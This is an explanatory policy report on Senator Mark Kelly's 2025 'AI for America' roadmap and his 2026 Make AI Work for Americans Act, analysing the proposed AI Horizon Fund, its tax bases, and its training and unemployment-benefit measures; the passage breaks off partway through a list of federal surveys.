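# Senator Mark Kelly's "AI for America" roadmap of 2025: its release, its proposals and the case he made for it

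## How the roadmap was released and what it contains

*AI for America* is a white paper of about twenty pages on US artificial intelligence policy. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, released it on 17 September 2025 and called it a roadmap. His main proposal is the AI Horizon Fund, a federal fund that large AI companies would pay into. The fund would spend the money on workers, energy and water infrastructure, and the responsible deployment of AI. The roadmap has no legal force. A bill to create the fund followed on 24 September 2026.

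Kelly entered the Senate at the end of 2020, after a career as a Navy test pilot and an astronaut. In 2022 he helped negotiate the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States, and he has since cited it as a model for AI policy. The comparison is limited because the AI Horizon Fund would put an industry's money toward public purposes, while the CHIPS Act subsidises an industry. Kelly is also a possible presidential candidate for 2028. *Mark Kelly*, Axios's report on his first public appearance with the roadmap, described him as trying to become a major Democratic voice on AI.

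### Washington in September 2025

On 23 July 2025, eight weeks before Kelly released his roadmap, the White House published its own strategy, America's AI Action Plan. The House Science Committee summarised the plan's three pillars in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) as faster innovation, American infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. President Trump signed three executive orders to accompany the plan. One eased federal permitting for data centers, the computing facilities where companies train and run AI models, and directed agencies to offer financial support to large projects.

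Kelly's roadmap and the White House's Action Plan are fairly close on several subjects. Both recommend AI skills in schools, training for the people who build and run AI infrastructure, and government evaluation of the most advanced models for security risks. Both also favour quicker permits. Axios called Kelly's proposals a sharp departure from the White House plan. The departure is over money, since the White House plan has no charge on AI companies to pay for these measures.

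Kelly's roadmap and the White House plan also differ in what is needed to carry them out. The Wilson Center, in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, counted 103 recommendations in the White House plan and found progress on most of them, largely through federal agencies, which a president can order to act. Kelly's proposed federal fund, with its own revenue, would need a law, and his party controlled neither chamber of Congress.

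Congress had passed no broad AI law. Earlier in 2025 it had passed one law against deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), with White House support. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said in the week of Kelly's release that he wanted to revive the effort against state rules, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025). Cruz had also introduced a bill to let developers test AI products while exempt from some federal rules.

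Democrats were looking for a message ahead of the 2026 midterm elections and were settling on workers. In July, moderate House Democrats had put out a strategy centred on the middle class. In the same week as Kelly's launch, Representative Ro Khanna of California argued that workers should share in the profits from higher productivity. Axios observed that the party had not worked out the details and had done little to regulate AI when it controlled Congress. Kelly's roadmap supplied some of the missing detail, most importantly a source of money.

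### How Kelly's office wrote it

Most of what is known about the drafting comes from Kelly's own account at Brookings, a Washington think tank, on 11 March 2026. In the transcript, *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026), he traces the roadmap to a Senate session with about twenty guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. He recalled that everybody spoke for about five minutes, and then "nothing happened". He asked his staff whether legislation was coming, and when none seemed to be moving, his office began its own paper.

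The session he remembered was almost certainly one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings that the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held in 2023. The group counted more than 150 experts across the series. It did go on to publish a policy roadmap, but no broad law followed.

Kelly said on the day of the release that he had gone to industry first. At Brookings he said that, before writing the roadmap, his office had talked to frontier AI companies, utilities, universities and businesses that planned to use AI. He named none of them, and the roadmap doesn't list the people consulted, so an outsider cannot tell what the companies asked for or whether any of them accepted the idea of paying. The matter appears to have been still open six months after the release, when Kelly was asked how to raise the revenue and said that his office was "still having conversations with AI companies".

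A frontier AI company develops the most capable AI models. Kelly uses the term in the roadmap without setting a threshold, such as a level of revenue or computing power, to show which companies he means. Elsewhere he refers instead to "leading AI companies", to the big companies "developing and deploying AI" and to those that benefit most from it. These groups differ, since a bank that runs its customer service on AI deploys the technology and may profit from it but doesn't build frontier models.

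Before the roadmap, Kelly's work on AI was mostly about public understanding of it. He and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which his office presented in *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy*. It would create a national AI literacy strategy, guidance on particular uses of AI and a media campaign. He also co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young and Brian Schatz, described in *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, that would have the Commerce Department run a public campaign on the benefits and risks of AI, including how to recognise deepfakes. Kelly returns to literacy and trust in the roadmap, where he recommends digital literacy training and AI "bootcamps" for workers, but neither bill included a precursor to the roadmap's fund.

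### The release and the endorsements

Kelly gave an interview to Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, before the release. "I kind of felt like we were lacking a real plan," he said, and he predicted that the country would regret not having acted sooner. Punchbowl ran the story on 17 September, the day the roadmap came out.

His office's press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, opens with two forecasts for 2030: there could be 12 million "job transitions" as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others, and data centers could account for up to 12 percent of national electricity demand. The release then raises "how to pay for it", which Kelly regarded as the neglected question in AI policy, and offers the AI Horizon Fund as the answer.

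Later the same day, Kelly discussed the roadmap with the journalist Ina Fried at Axios's AI+ DC Summit in Washington. In *ICYMI*, his office's selection of excerpts, he described the fund as a partnership in which companies contribute because their own success depends on it. He said he hoped for Republican support. Asked about legislation, he said it would come "eventually", and Axios reported two days later that he had no immediate plans for a bill.

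The roadmap came with a sheet of supporters' statements, the law firm Akin noted in *Sen. Kelly Unveils "AI for America" Plan* (2025). The Washington Examiner put the number at nearly two dozen supporters in *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents 'AI for America' roadmap*. Julie Su, acting labor secretary under President Biden, wrote that the proposals would make those who profit from AI responsible for sharing the gains with workers. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, wrote that companies and markets could not solve these problems alone. The list also included the presidents of Arizona's two largest universities and the head of the state's labor federation.

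Kelly's office collected more support from social media in a press round-up, *In the News*. Barack Obama wrote that "we need more ideas like the ones" Kelly had outlined. The Teamsters, a large labor union, thanked him for recognising that organised labor needed a say. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the paper interesting and "a good starting point", and added that AI's current direction needed more oversight.

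These statements are warm but mostly general. Obama asked for more ideas of this kind without singling out the fund, and Acemoglu praised the roadmap as a beginning. Some supporters also lead organisations that could expect to receive money, since Kelly wants to fund union apprenticeships and training at universities and community colleges. Neither the Examiner's account nor Kelly's round-up includes an endorsement from a frontier AI company, which might have to pay. But IBM and BSA, a software trade association, had supported his Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would cost the industry nothing.

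Reporters also described the fund more bluntly than Kelly did. He writes of "contributions" and "revenues", and the word "tax" appears in the roadmap only in "taxpayers". In the excerpts that Kelly's office reprinted, the Arizona Republic said he was urging a new tax on AI companies' revenues, and the Huffington Post referred to several potential "fees or taxes". The office also reprinted Axios' judgment that there was no clear path to enacting the proposals soon.

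On Friday 19 September Kelly presented the roadmap by video link at Arizona State University in Tempe. The university's president, Michael Crow, moderated the panel, which ASU News covered in *Sen. Kelly, ASU President Crow discuss AI industry workforce training* (2025). Su said that data centers depend on things people traditionally think of as public goods, and that private companies should do more to meet their own needs. Jason Goldman, who worked at Google and Twitter before becoming the Obama White House's first chief digital officer, said that people in technology companies at the start of a boom believe so firmly in what they are building that they treat the problems as bugs to deal with later.

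Kelly kept promoting the roadmap through the autumn. Semafor's *How do we ensure AI remains humanity's greatest tool*, announcing an AI safety event on 29 September, lists him as a speaker. On 20 November he gave a keynote about his proposals at Stanford University, which SIEPR covered in *Cutting through the AI noise*.

### A white paper and a bill

A white paper is a document in which a politician, government or organisation describes a problem and argues for ways to deal with it. Anyone can publish one without a vote. A bill is the text of a proposed law. A member of Congress introduces it, it normally goes to a committee, and it becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

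A bill that charges companies must specify which companies pay, how much, and which agency collects the money. Kelly left these questions open in his white paper, calling his list of possible revenue sources "a starting point for conversation". The roadmap explicitly calls for Congress to pass legislation in only one place, where Kelly asks for AI training at public job centers.

Kelly defended his choice to consult first and then legislate at Brookings. He said some members of Congress write a "messaging bill" to make a point, never expecting it to become law. His argument is reasonable, although a white paper can serve as a message just as well as a bill, and in September 2025 a Democratic senator had little chance of passing either kind of bill.

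### The five chapters

In the executive summary of the roadmap Kelly sets out to build a strong AI industry that protects workers and consumers, drives innovation and powers new infrastructure. He wants "an AI boom for all, not another tech bubble for the few". The principle underneath is that AI companies should strengthen the workforce, the energy system and the public resources they draw on. If they strain them instead, he argues, they endanger their own growth and lose public support. (The summary also dates the first Moon landing to 1960, nine years too early, which is an odd slip in a former astronaut's paper.)

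Five numbered chapters follow.

| Chapter | Pages | Numbered recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI Horizon Fund | 3–6 | 2 |
| 2. Securing Workers' Future in the AI Economy | 7–12 | 6 |
| 3. Building Infrastructure for Responsible AI Growth | 13–16 | 8 |
| 4. Earning Public Trust in AI | 17–18 | none |
| 5. What's Next | 19 | none |

The first chapter covers Kelly's proposed federal trust fund, which would run on mandatory spending, meaning money that a standing law provides without a new vote in Congress each year. Kelly names several ways companies might pay into the fund.

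The chapter on workers is the longest. Kelly wants different help for people who are starting out, people whose jobs will change and people who will lose their jobs. He would expand apprenticeships and short courses, and make certificates portable, so that an employer in Georgia would recognise training from Arizona. He proposes an "AI economic adjustment program" for displaced workers, with more generous unemployment insurance. He also wants the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect better and faster data on how AI affects jobs.

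Kelly bases the infrastructure chapter on three principles: companies should pay for the new equipment they need, the equipment should be sustainable and reliable, and data centers should benefit the places that host them. Data centers used about 4 percent of the nation's electricity when he wrote, up from less than 2 percent in 2018. His eight recommendations include geothermal and nuclear power, quicker permits, public reporting of energy and water use, and financing that would keep the cost of new power plants off household bills.

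In the two-page chapter on public trust, Kelly writes that developers must test new models rigorously before release. He suggests as "one approach" a requirement for red-teaming, in which trusted outsiders deliberately try to make a model cause harm. The rest of the chapter is mostly questions, including a list of six on subjects such as AI on the battlefield, the protection of children and who is accountable when AI causes harm. In *Democrats pivot on AI*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, interpreted the roadmap as a turn away from the Biden administration's emphasis on regulating AI and towards taxing the industry and spending the proceeds. The roadmap's proportions support that reading, with ten pages on workers and infrastructure and two on safety. But Kelly also proposes mandatory testing before release, which would be a substantial regulation.

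In the one-page last chapter, Kelly promises to spend the next few months listening to "a wide variety of stakeholders and experts" and sets no date for a bill.

Public benefit and American competitiveness run through the whole paper, from the subtitle, "A roadmap for lasting leadership that benefits all Americans", to the final paragraph, though neither has its own chapter. Kelly connects the two by arguing that America leads in AI because of its skilled workers, universities and infrastructure, so money that companies put into these also protects the lead. He can therefore present the fund as an investment in the industry's own future as well as a matter of fairness. The same argument explains why a recommendation on training can turn into one about rivalry with other countries. The roadmap mentions China only once, in the chapter on workers, where Kelly argues for making chips and energy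 equipment in the United States.

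## The AI Horizon Fund: who would pay and how

Kelly's roadmap presents the AI Horizon Fund as "one path". Most of the chapter on the fund is argument, and only a few lines describe its design.

### The fund in the roadmap

Sen. Mark Kelly's office describes the fund as a federal trust fund, an account for which the law reserves certain revenue for certain uses. The Highway Trust Fund, for example, takes in fuel taxes and pays for roads. Spending from Kelly's fund would be mandatory, so a hostile majority in Congress could not cut off its money just by leaving it out of the yearly budget, though it could still repeal the law. Reserved revenue is also only as dependable as whatever is taxed. Congress has had to top up the Highway Trust Fund from general revenue since 2008 because fuel taxes no longer cover the spending.

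Kelly wants clear accountability for the people who run the fund, and a structure "insulated from short-term political or business pressures". He also wants educators, workers, unions, experts and industry to guide the spending, and state and federal agencies to coordinate their work through the fund. These aims conflict, because a company that pays into the fund and also advises on its spending is a source of business pressure. Fixed terms or reserved seats might partly resolve this, but Kelly proposes no rule for appointments.

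He lists three things on which Congress might base the payments:

- large-scale use of public resources, "like power, water, and land"
- profits from digital advertising tools that run on AI
- "AI-based revenue windfalls"

Each would fall on different companies. Data center operators would pay the charge on power, water and land whether or not they were profitable, and it would rise with the strain on the grid. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon sell most digital advertising in the United States, so they would pay most of the advertising charge. A charge on windfalls, or unusually large gains, would fall on companies that nobody can identify in advance. Kelly also suggests that money from outdated federal programs could form part of the initial investment, but he does not name any.

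Kelly gives no rates, revenue estimate or threshold at which a company would start to pay, and he names no governing body. When reporters asked about the mechanism, he replied that a tax was in the realm of possibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. The Reason Foundation concluded that the effect on innovation would depend on how large the contributions were and how the government spent them.

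### Three taxes in the 2026 bill

By September 2026 Kelly no longer spoke of contributions. In a Senate speech on September 22, he said that the country could not expect corporations to help "out of the goodness of their hearts". Two days later he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. His press release, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), describes a dedicated federal trust fund and companies that "pay their fair share".

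The bill would create three taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026): one on digital advertising revenue, one on the use of AI (measured by the data it generates), and one on the "excess profits" of AI firms. These taxes only partly match the roadmap's list.

| Base in the roadmap | Base in the bill | Would a loss-making company owe it? |
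|---|---|---|
| Use of power, water and land | None among the three taxes | – |
| Profits from AI-powered advertising tools | Digital advertising revenue | Yes |
| AI-based revenue windfalls | Excess profits of AI firms | No |
| Not on the list | AI usage, by data generated | Yes |

Kelly has changed the advertising tax to apply to revenue instead of profits, and to digital advertising in general instead of AI-powered tools. Both changes make the tax easier to collect, because officials would not have to decide which part of an advertising system counts as AI or how much of the profit comes from it. But a tax on revenue ignores costs. At a hypothetical rate of 3 percent, two companies that each sell $100 of advertising would each owe $3. That would be 7.5 percent of the profit for a company with $60 in costs and 60 percent for a company with $95 in costs. The tax is also less closely tied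 to AI than it was in the roadmap, since a company would owe it on its advertising sales however little AI had to do with them.

The excess-profits tax is the closest to the original list. It requires legislators to define a normal profit and tax anything above it. Congress did this during both world wars and the Korean War, basing normal profit on a company's earlier earnings or its return on capital. Earlier earnings would be a poor measure for a young AI company that loses money for years and then becomes very profitable, because nearly all of its profit would count as excess.

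The usage tax is new, and its main attraction is that revenue grows as people use more AI, whether or not the companies selling it make money. Three House Democrats, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, proposed a similar tax in their own bill (Fortune, 2026). It would tax either the value of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or the revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is at 5 percent or less, and would increase as unemployment rises.

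In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, one of that bill's backers said that a direct tax on AI grows as AI displaces more people, while corporate profits "could be related or unrelated" to AI. The backer added that charging the higher of the two amounts stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The interviewer raised economists' usual objection that taxing a business input is less efficient than taxing profits. An input tax can discourage a hospital or a small manufacturer from using AI even where it would save them money, while a profits tax doesn't affect that choice.

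### The missing charge on power, water and land

The three taxes omit the first base on the roadmap's list, the use of public resources. That is a considerable change, because Kelly had used this case to explain the fund. Broadband Breakfast reported that he described it as a pool of money from data-center companies that would pay for electrical infrastructure and more capacity. He complained that technology companies arrived late in places where resources were already short and asked for as much energy as 50,000 homes use, which he said "doesn't go over very well in the desert."

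Other Democrats were working on the same issue. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) mentioned an excise tax on the energy that data centers use among the ideas circulating that June. In an August white paper, Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee, proposed taxing data-center operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate" to support workers and communities (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Kelly may have preferred to leave the subject to them, or to address it through electricity rates.

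There is a reasonable case for using utility rates instead of a federal charge. Data centers are customers of the utilities, as the Reason Foundation argued, so if they pay too little for the equipment they need, state and local regulators can correct that more directly than a federal charge would. The drawback of dropping the charge is that none of the three taxes would give a company a direct reason to use less electricity or water, or to build somewhere with more water than Arizona. The programs that Roll Call lists in the bill are for workers, entrepreneurs and small businesses, so the infrastructure half of the original fund seems to have been dropped along with the charge.

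Roll Call's account of Kelly's three taxes doesn't include their rates or how large a company would have to be to owe them. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, called the revenue proposals "admirably detailed" in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a set of endorsements published by Kelly's office. But the office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes would raise in a year.

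### A tax by the kilobyte

In a Bloomberg Tax column, Andrew Leahey (2026) criticized the details of the usage tax. He pointed out that the bill taxes "computational processing" and defines a unit of processing as "10 kilobytes of binary data", which he counted among its "odd choices". The column's headline was about the bill's struggle to link technology with economic harms.

Whatever the rate, the tax on a one-megabyte image would be more than 300 times the tax on a page of text. A character of plain English text takes up about one byte, so a 500-word page with roughly 3,000 characters takes up about 3,000 bytes, or 3 kilobytes. That is 0.3 of a taxable unit, while the image is 1,000 kilobytes, or 100 units. At a hypothetical rate of a tenth of a cent per unit, the tax would be 0.03 cents on the page and 10 cents on the image.

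| What the AI produces | Approximate size | Taxable units |
|---|---|---|
| One page of text | 3 kilobytes | 0.3 |
| A ten-page legal memo | 30 kilobytes | 3 |
| 10,000 lines of computer code | 400 kilobytes | 40 |
| One image | 1,000 kilobytes | 100 |
| Five minutes of speech at telephone quality | 2,400 kilobytes | 240 |

The legal memo might replace a day of a paralegal's work, and the code might replace weeks of a programmer's. The image might be a birthday card picture that nobody would have paid an artist to draw, yet it costs the most of the three. Call centers are an even clearer case. An AI agent that speaks for five minutes says about 750 words, and the same words typed into a chat window come to less than half a unit. If two companies cut the same number of telephone jobs, one using a talking agent and the other a chatbot that gave the same answers, the first would therefore owe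 roughly 500 times as much as the second.

File size is also a poor measure of computation. A model can work on a hard problem for hours and return a single page, which may be a smaller file than an image made in seconds. A company could also cut its tax by compressing its files. Compressing an image from 1,000 kilobytes to 200 would reduce it from 100 units to 20, even though the AI had done the same work for the same user.

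The price customers pay is probably a better tax base than bytes or tokens. An employer will pay more for AI that does the work of a salaried employee than for AI that writes a birthday card, so a tax on revenue at least roughly follows the economic effect. The House bill uses revenue as one of its two tax bases. Bytes do have an advantage over tokens, because they are easy to count and the same for every company. The size of a token depends on how each developer has built its model, a loophole that worried the bill's backers.

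### The first $30 billion and the council

Kelly's bill would start the fund with a $30 billion appropriation, because new taxes take time to bring in money and people who lose their jobs in the meantime can't wait for it. The fund would repay the Treasury over time. This replaces the roadmap's suggestion of taking money from outdated programs, which would have meant fighting the defenders of each one.

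The arrangement is a loan from taxpayers to a fund that AI companies are supposed to finance. If the fund repaid it over ten years without interest, for example, the first $3 billion of tax revenue each year would go to the Treasury. The missing revenue estimate matters because, if the taxes raised less than Kelly hopes, the fund would have to cut its programs or repay more slowly, and the public would pay part of the cost.

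A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. This membership broadly follows the roadmap's list of advisers. Roll Call's description doesn't mention seats for the companies that would pay. How well the council could resist political pressure would depend on who appoints its members and who can dismiss them.

### Is it fair to single out one industry?

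The Reason Foundation objected to the fund in principle as soon as the roadmap came out. It argued that AI companies already pay taxes like any other business, so Kelly was proposing a redistribution that singles out the earnings from one kind of innovation. It also warned that a large levy spent on programs of doubtful value would leave companies with less to invest in research.

In the same article, Reason also cited a precedent that supports the levy. The Universal Service Fund requires telecommunications companies to pay into a pool that subsidises telephone and broadband service in rural and underserved areas. A levy on one industry for a public purpose would therefore not be new, though it is rare in technology. The precedent is imperfect because telecommunications companies are paying for telecommunications service, and every new subscriber makes the network more useful to the rest.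 Kelly would collect from AI and advertising companies and spend the money on workers in any trade. The roadmap's argument that the industry needs skilled workers supports charging it to train electricians and technicians, but is a weaker reason to charge it for helping a displaced accountant.

Kelly's supporters argue more directly that the companies should pay for the damage they cause. In one of the statements Kelly collected, Jon Shirley, the former Microsoft president who had also endorsed the roadmap, wrote that companies "ushering in AI should pay to fix the societal harms". Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, openly called the measure "a Big Tech tax". Shirley's argument best supports the usage tax, at least if someone finds a better unit for it. It supports a tax on advertising much less, because advertising has little to do with job losses.

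Another reply is that the tax system already favors the industry. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper by Asad Ramzanali (2026) for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received a total of $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The paper added that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so revenue would fall if AI shifted income from wages to the owners of capital.

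These figures weaken Reason's point that AI companies pay like everyone else, but they don't by themselves justify Kelly's taxes, because a government that thinks its tax breaks favour machines over people can change those breaks instead. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, recommended something similar in August 2026. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes its suggestion of depreciation rules that would put AI and automation "on a roughly neutral footing relative to labor". Such a reform would apply to every industry, but it would not by itself create a fund for workers.

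### Taxing companies that lose money

Puck, a political and business news outlet, raised the more practical difficulty in 2025 that few companies other than chipmakers were making a profit from AI. Kelly's office included the remark in its press round-up, *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*. Kelly writes in the roadmap of the "enormous profits" of leading AI companies, which was true of the large technology firms but not of the specialist developers.

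A year later the difficulty was only partly resolved. Ramzanali wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still unprofitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax, while the five large companies earned plenty from selling AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. The excess-profits tax would collect nothing from the three developers while they remained unprofitable. The advertising tax would fall mainly on Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. Only the usage tax would raise much from the companies people usually associate with AI, which may be why Kelly added it. It would also increase those companies' losses while they depend on investors.

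The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that generally prefers low and broad taxes, called it misguided to design policy now on the assumption that drastic disruption is imminent. It opposed an excise tax on AI, the kind of tax usually put on goods such as cigarettes and gasoline, and cited Kelly's original proposal as an example. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, rejected taxes on computing power and traced the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a tax on robots.

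Jason Goldman, who had joined Kelly's panel in Tempe, took the opposing view when he endorsed the bill. Early in his career he built internet platforms and "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did". Kelly says much the same about social media. The two sides could compromise on a tax that starts low and rises with unemployment, as in the House bill, because companies would pay little if the disruption never came.

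### Sanders's alternative and the status of the bill

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had proposed a much more radical plan in June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give the government half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. The proceeds would fund dividends to taxpayers, as well as education, health care and housing. A tax on shares reaches companies that have value but no profits. Kelly would instead leave ownership and voting rights unchanged and collect money as it comes in.

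Roll Call reported that on 25 September, the day after Kelly introduced his bill, neither it nor Sanders's bill had any co-sponsors. Voters seem more willing than senators to support such measures. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. If Kelly's bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, as all pending bills do, and he would have to reintroduce it.

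## What the money would buy: help for workers and data-center infrastructure

Kelly makes fourteen recommendations in the two spending chapters of his 2025 roadmap, "AI for America," but doesn't say how much any of them would cost. His 2026 bill is much more specific about help for workers. It specifies a level of unemployment benefits and would create a new grant program.

### Twelve million job transitions

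Kelly took his forecast of 12 million "job transitions" by 2030 from McKinsey Global Institute (2023), the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The institute counted the net number of jobs that shrinking occupations would lose by then. If the country had 1 million clerks and would need only 900,000, that would add 100,000 transitions, whether employers laid clerks off or just didn't replace those who retired. More than 80 percent of the transitions were in four kinds of work, including customer service and food service, according to *Will generative AI be good for US workers*. The forecast covered other kinds of automation as well as generative AI.

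McKinsey (2024) described almost 12 million occupational transitions as "in line with the prepandemic norm" for the United States, while a similar total in Europe would be double its earlier pace. Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune's *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* that 12 million people would have to look for jobs in new fields, but that there would be no mass unemployment.

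Kelly repeated McKinsey's forecast accurately in the roadmap. In March 2026, however, he told an audience at Brookings that "we could wind up with 12 million unemployed people" by 2030 or a little later (Urbach, 2026, *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation*). McKinsey had made no such forecast. For comparison, a little over 7 million Americans were unemployed when the roadmap came out, and about 15 million were unemployed at the worst point after the 2008 financial crisis.

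McKinsey's number may still turn out too low. It dates from July 2023, and AI systems have since gone from drafting text to carrying out long tasks by themselves. Economists at Stanford found in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. The Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole labor market that autumn and found no discernible disruption. Both findings can be right, because a company can stop hiring beginners long before it lays anyone off. In October 2026, Blake (2026) wrote in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment. Still, in an August Gallup survey cited by Roll Call, 27 percent of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete.

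### Training

Four of the six recommendations on workers are mainly about training. Kelly wants the fund to pay for union apprenticeships, community-college courses and partnerships with employers. The training would cover clean energy as well as AI, because data centers need power plants and transmission lines. He also points to a program at the Maricopa Community Colleges, in the Phoenix area, that prepares people for chip-manufacturing jobs in ten days. To make certificates portable, training programs would share curricula and tests and ask data-center companies and their suppliers which skills they need.

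He would also have Congress require American Job Centers, the public offices that help people find work, to teach AI literacy. He would expand individual training accounts, the course vouchers provided under the main federal job-training law.

Kelly calls the apprenticeship model "proven", but none of his fifteen endnotes cites an evaluation of a training program. The evidence varies by type of program. In a large randomised trial for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica found that access to federal training money had not raised people's earnings after 30 months. Trials of programs that train people for a particular local industry, with employers involved from the start, have found substantial gains. This is a reason to prefer Kelly's industry partnerships to his training accounts. Apprenticeships also have the advantage that an employer has already agreed to hire and pay the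 apprentice, but this means federal money can't expand them far beyond the jobs employers have to fill.

The 2026 bill adds help for people struggling to find a first job. According to Roll Call, which quotes the text, it would fund "paid service-to-career pathways" into work that depends on human judgment, trust or physical presence. In endorsements that Senator Mark Kelly collected, Reverend Al Sharpton described this as "paid work that carries a credential", and Gene Sperling called it a major expansion of national service that would let entry-level workers squeezed out by AI gain experience and managerial skills.

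This is a sensible answer to the Stanford finding, since unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover graduates who have never had a job. But many of the jobs that fit the description, such as caring for the elderly, pay less than the office jobs that AI threatens, and a grant for a period of service doesn't raise their pay.

### Why Kelly wants to avoid another Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, was the main federal program for workers who lost their jobs to imports. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether foreign trade had contributed to the layoffs. If it had, the workers could get training and income support after their ordinary unemployment benefits ran out.

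Kelly writes that programs like this one "too often failed workers". He argues that Congress underfunded them and that they struggled to keep up with a fast-changing labor market. He wants an "AI economic adjustment program" that would reach people both before and after a major disruption. He says workers will need more advance notice, but doesn't say how much. He also doesn't mention that in July 2022 the Labor Department lost its authority to approve new groups of workers because Congress had not renewed it.

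Evaluations of the old program have produced conflicting results. Mathematica found in 2012 that four years after losing their jobs, participants were earning less than similar nonparticipants, partly because they had spent so long in training. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, and found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. If Hyman is right, the help was worth having, and the program's main failure was that too few people got it.

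Workers would find it even harder to prove that AI took their jobs than to prove that trade did. An investigator can check whether steel imports rose before a mill closed, but can't as easily show that a copywriter lost her job because of AI if her employer had also lost a client. If a company uses AI and never advertises a vacancy, nobody files a petition over the missing job. The roadmap leaves open whether a worker would have to prove that AI was responsible. The 2026 bill appears to avoid the problem by raising unemployment benefits in general.

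### Three-quarters of a paycheck

The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's former pay for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the 26 weeks.

In Arizona, Kelly's state, the same worker would get less than half of that today. The state raised its maximum benefit to $320 a week in 2022, which is 32 percent of this worker's pay. It pays for at most 24 weeks when its unemployment rate is below 5 percent, for a total of $7,680.

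At $19,500 each, the $30 billion that would start the fund could cover about 1.5 million such workers if the government spent it on nothing else. It would cover more if states kept paying their present benefits and the fund only made up the difference. For the Arizona worker, the difference is $430 a week, or $11,180 over 26 weeks if the state also paid for that long. At that amount per worker, $30 billion would cover about 2.7 million people.

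A general increase would also go to people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. States paid out roughly $35 billion in regular unemployment benefits in 2024, a year of low unemployment, and replaced about 40 percent of lost wages on average. Raising that to 75 percent would cost about another $30 billion a year. By this rough estimate, the starting money would last about a year in a good labor market. The new taxes would then have to pay for the program, along with the training and the service grants.

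Economists' usual objection to high unemployment benefits is that people take longer to find work when they have more to live on. Kelly considers some of that delay useful, since he wants to give workers "the time to figure out what's next for them". A bookkeeper who takes the first warehouse job on offer may never use her skills again. The case for giving workers more time is weaker when employers are still hiring in their old occupation. Higher benefits can also be hard to administer. In 2020 Congress gave every unemployed person the same extra $600 a week, partly because many states' aging computer systems could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's wages.

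On 23 October 2026 Ron Wyden, a fellow Democrat, introduced a competing bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would double the length of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Blake gives the trigger as an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent, which the country as a whole has reached only twice this century. Wyden's bill would also set federal minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. Congress could combine the two bills, since Wyden's is designed for a slump and Kelly's would raise payments at any time. Wyden's bill started with three co-sponsors, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, while Kelly's started with none.

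### Two letters to the administration

Some of what Kelly wants for workers needs no new fund. In the roadmap he asks the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track where companies use AI, which jobs appear and disappear, and whether retraining works, with reporting in real time. He followed this up in a letter to the bureau, the Labor Department and the Census Bureau with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, Missouri Republican. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Warner, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Letter Pushing for Better Federal Data* lists three surveys that the senators want to expand:

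- the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, would get supplements about AI
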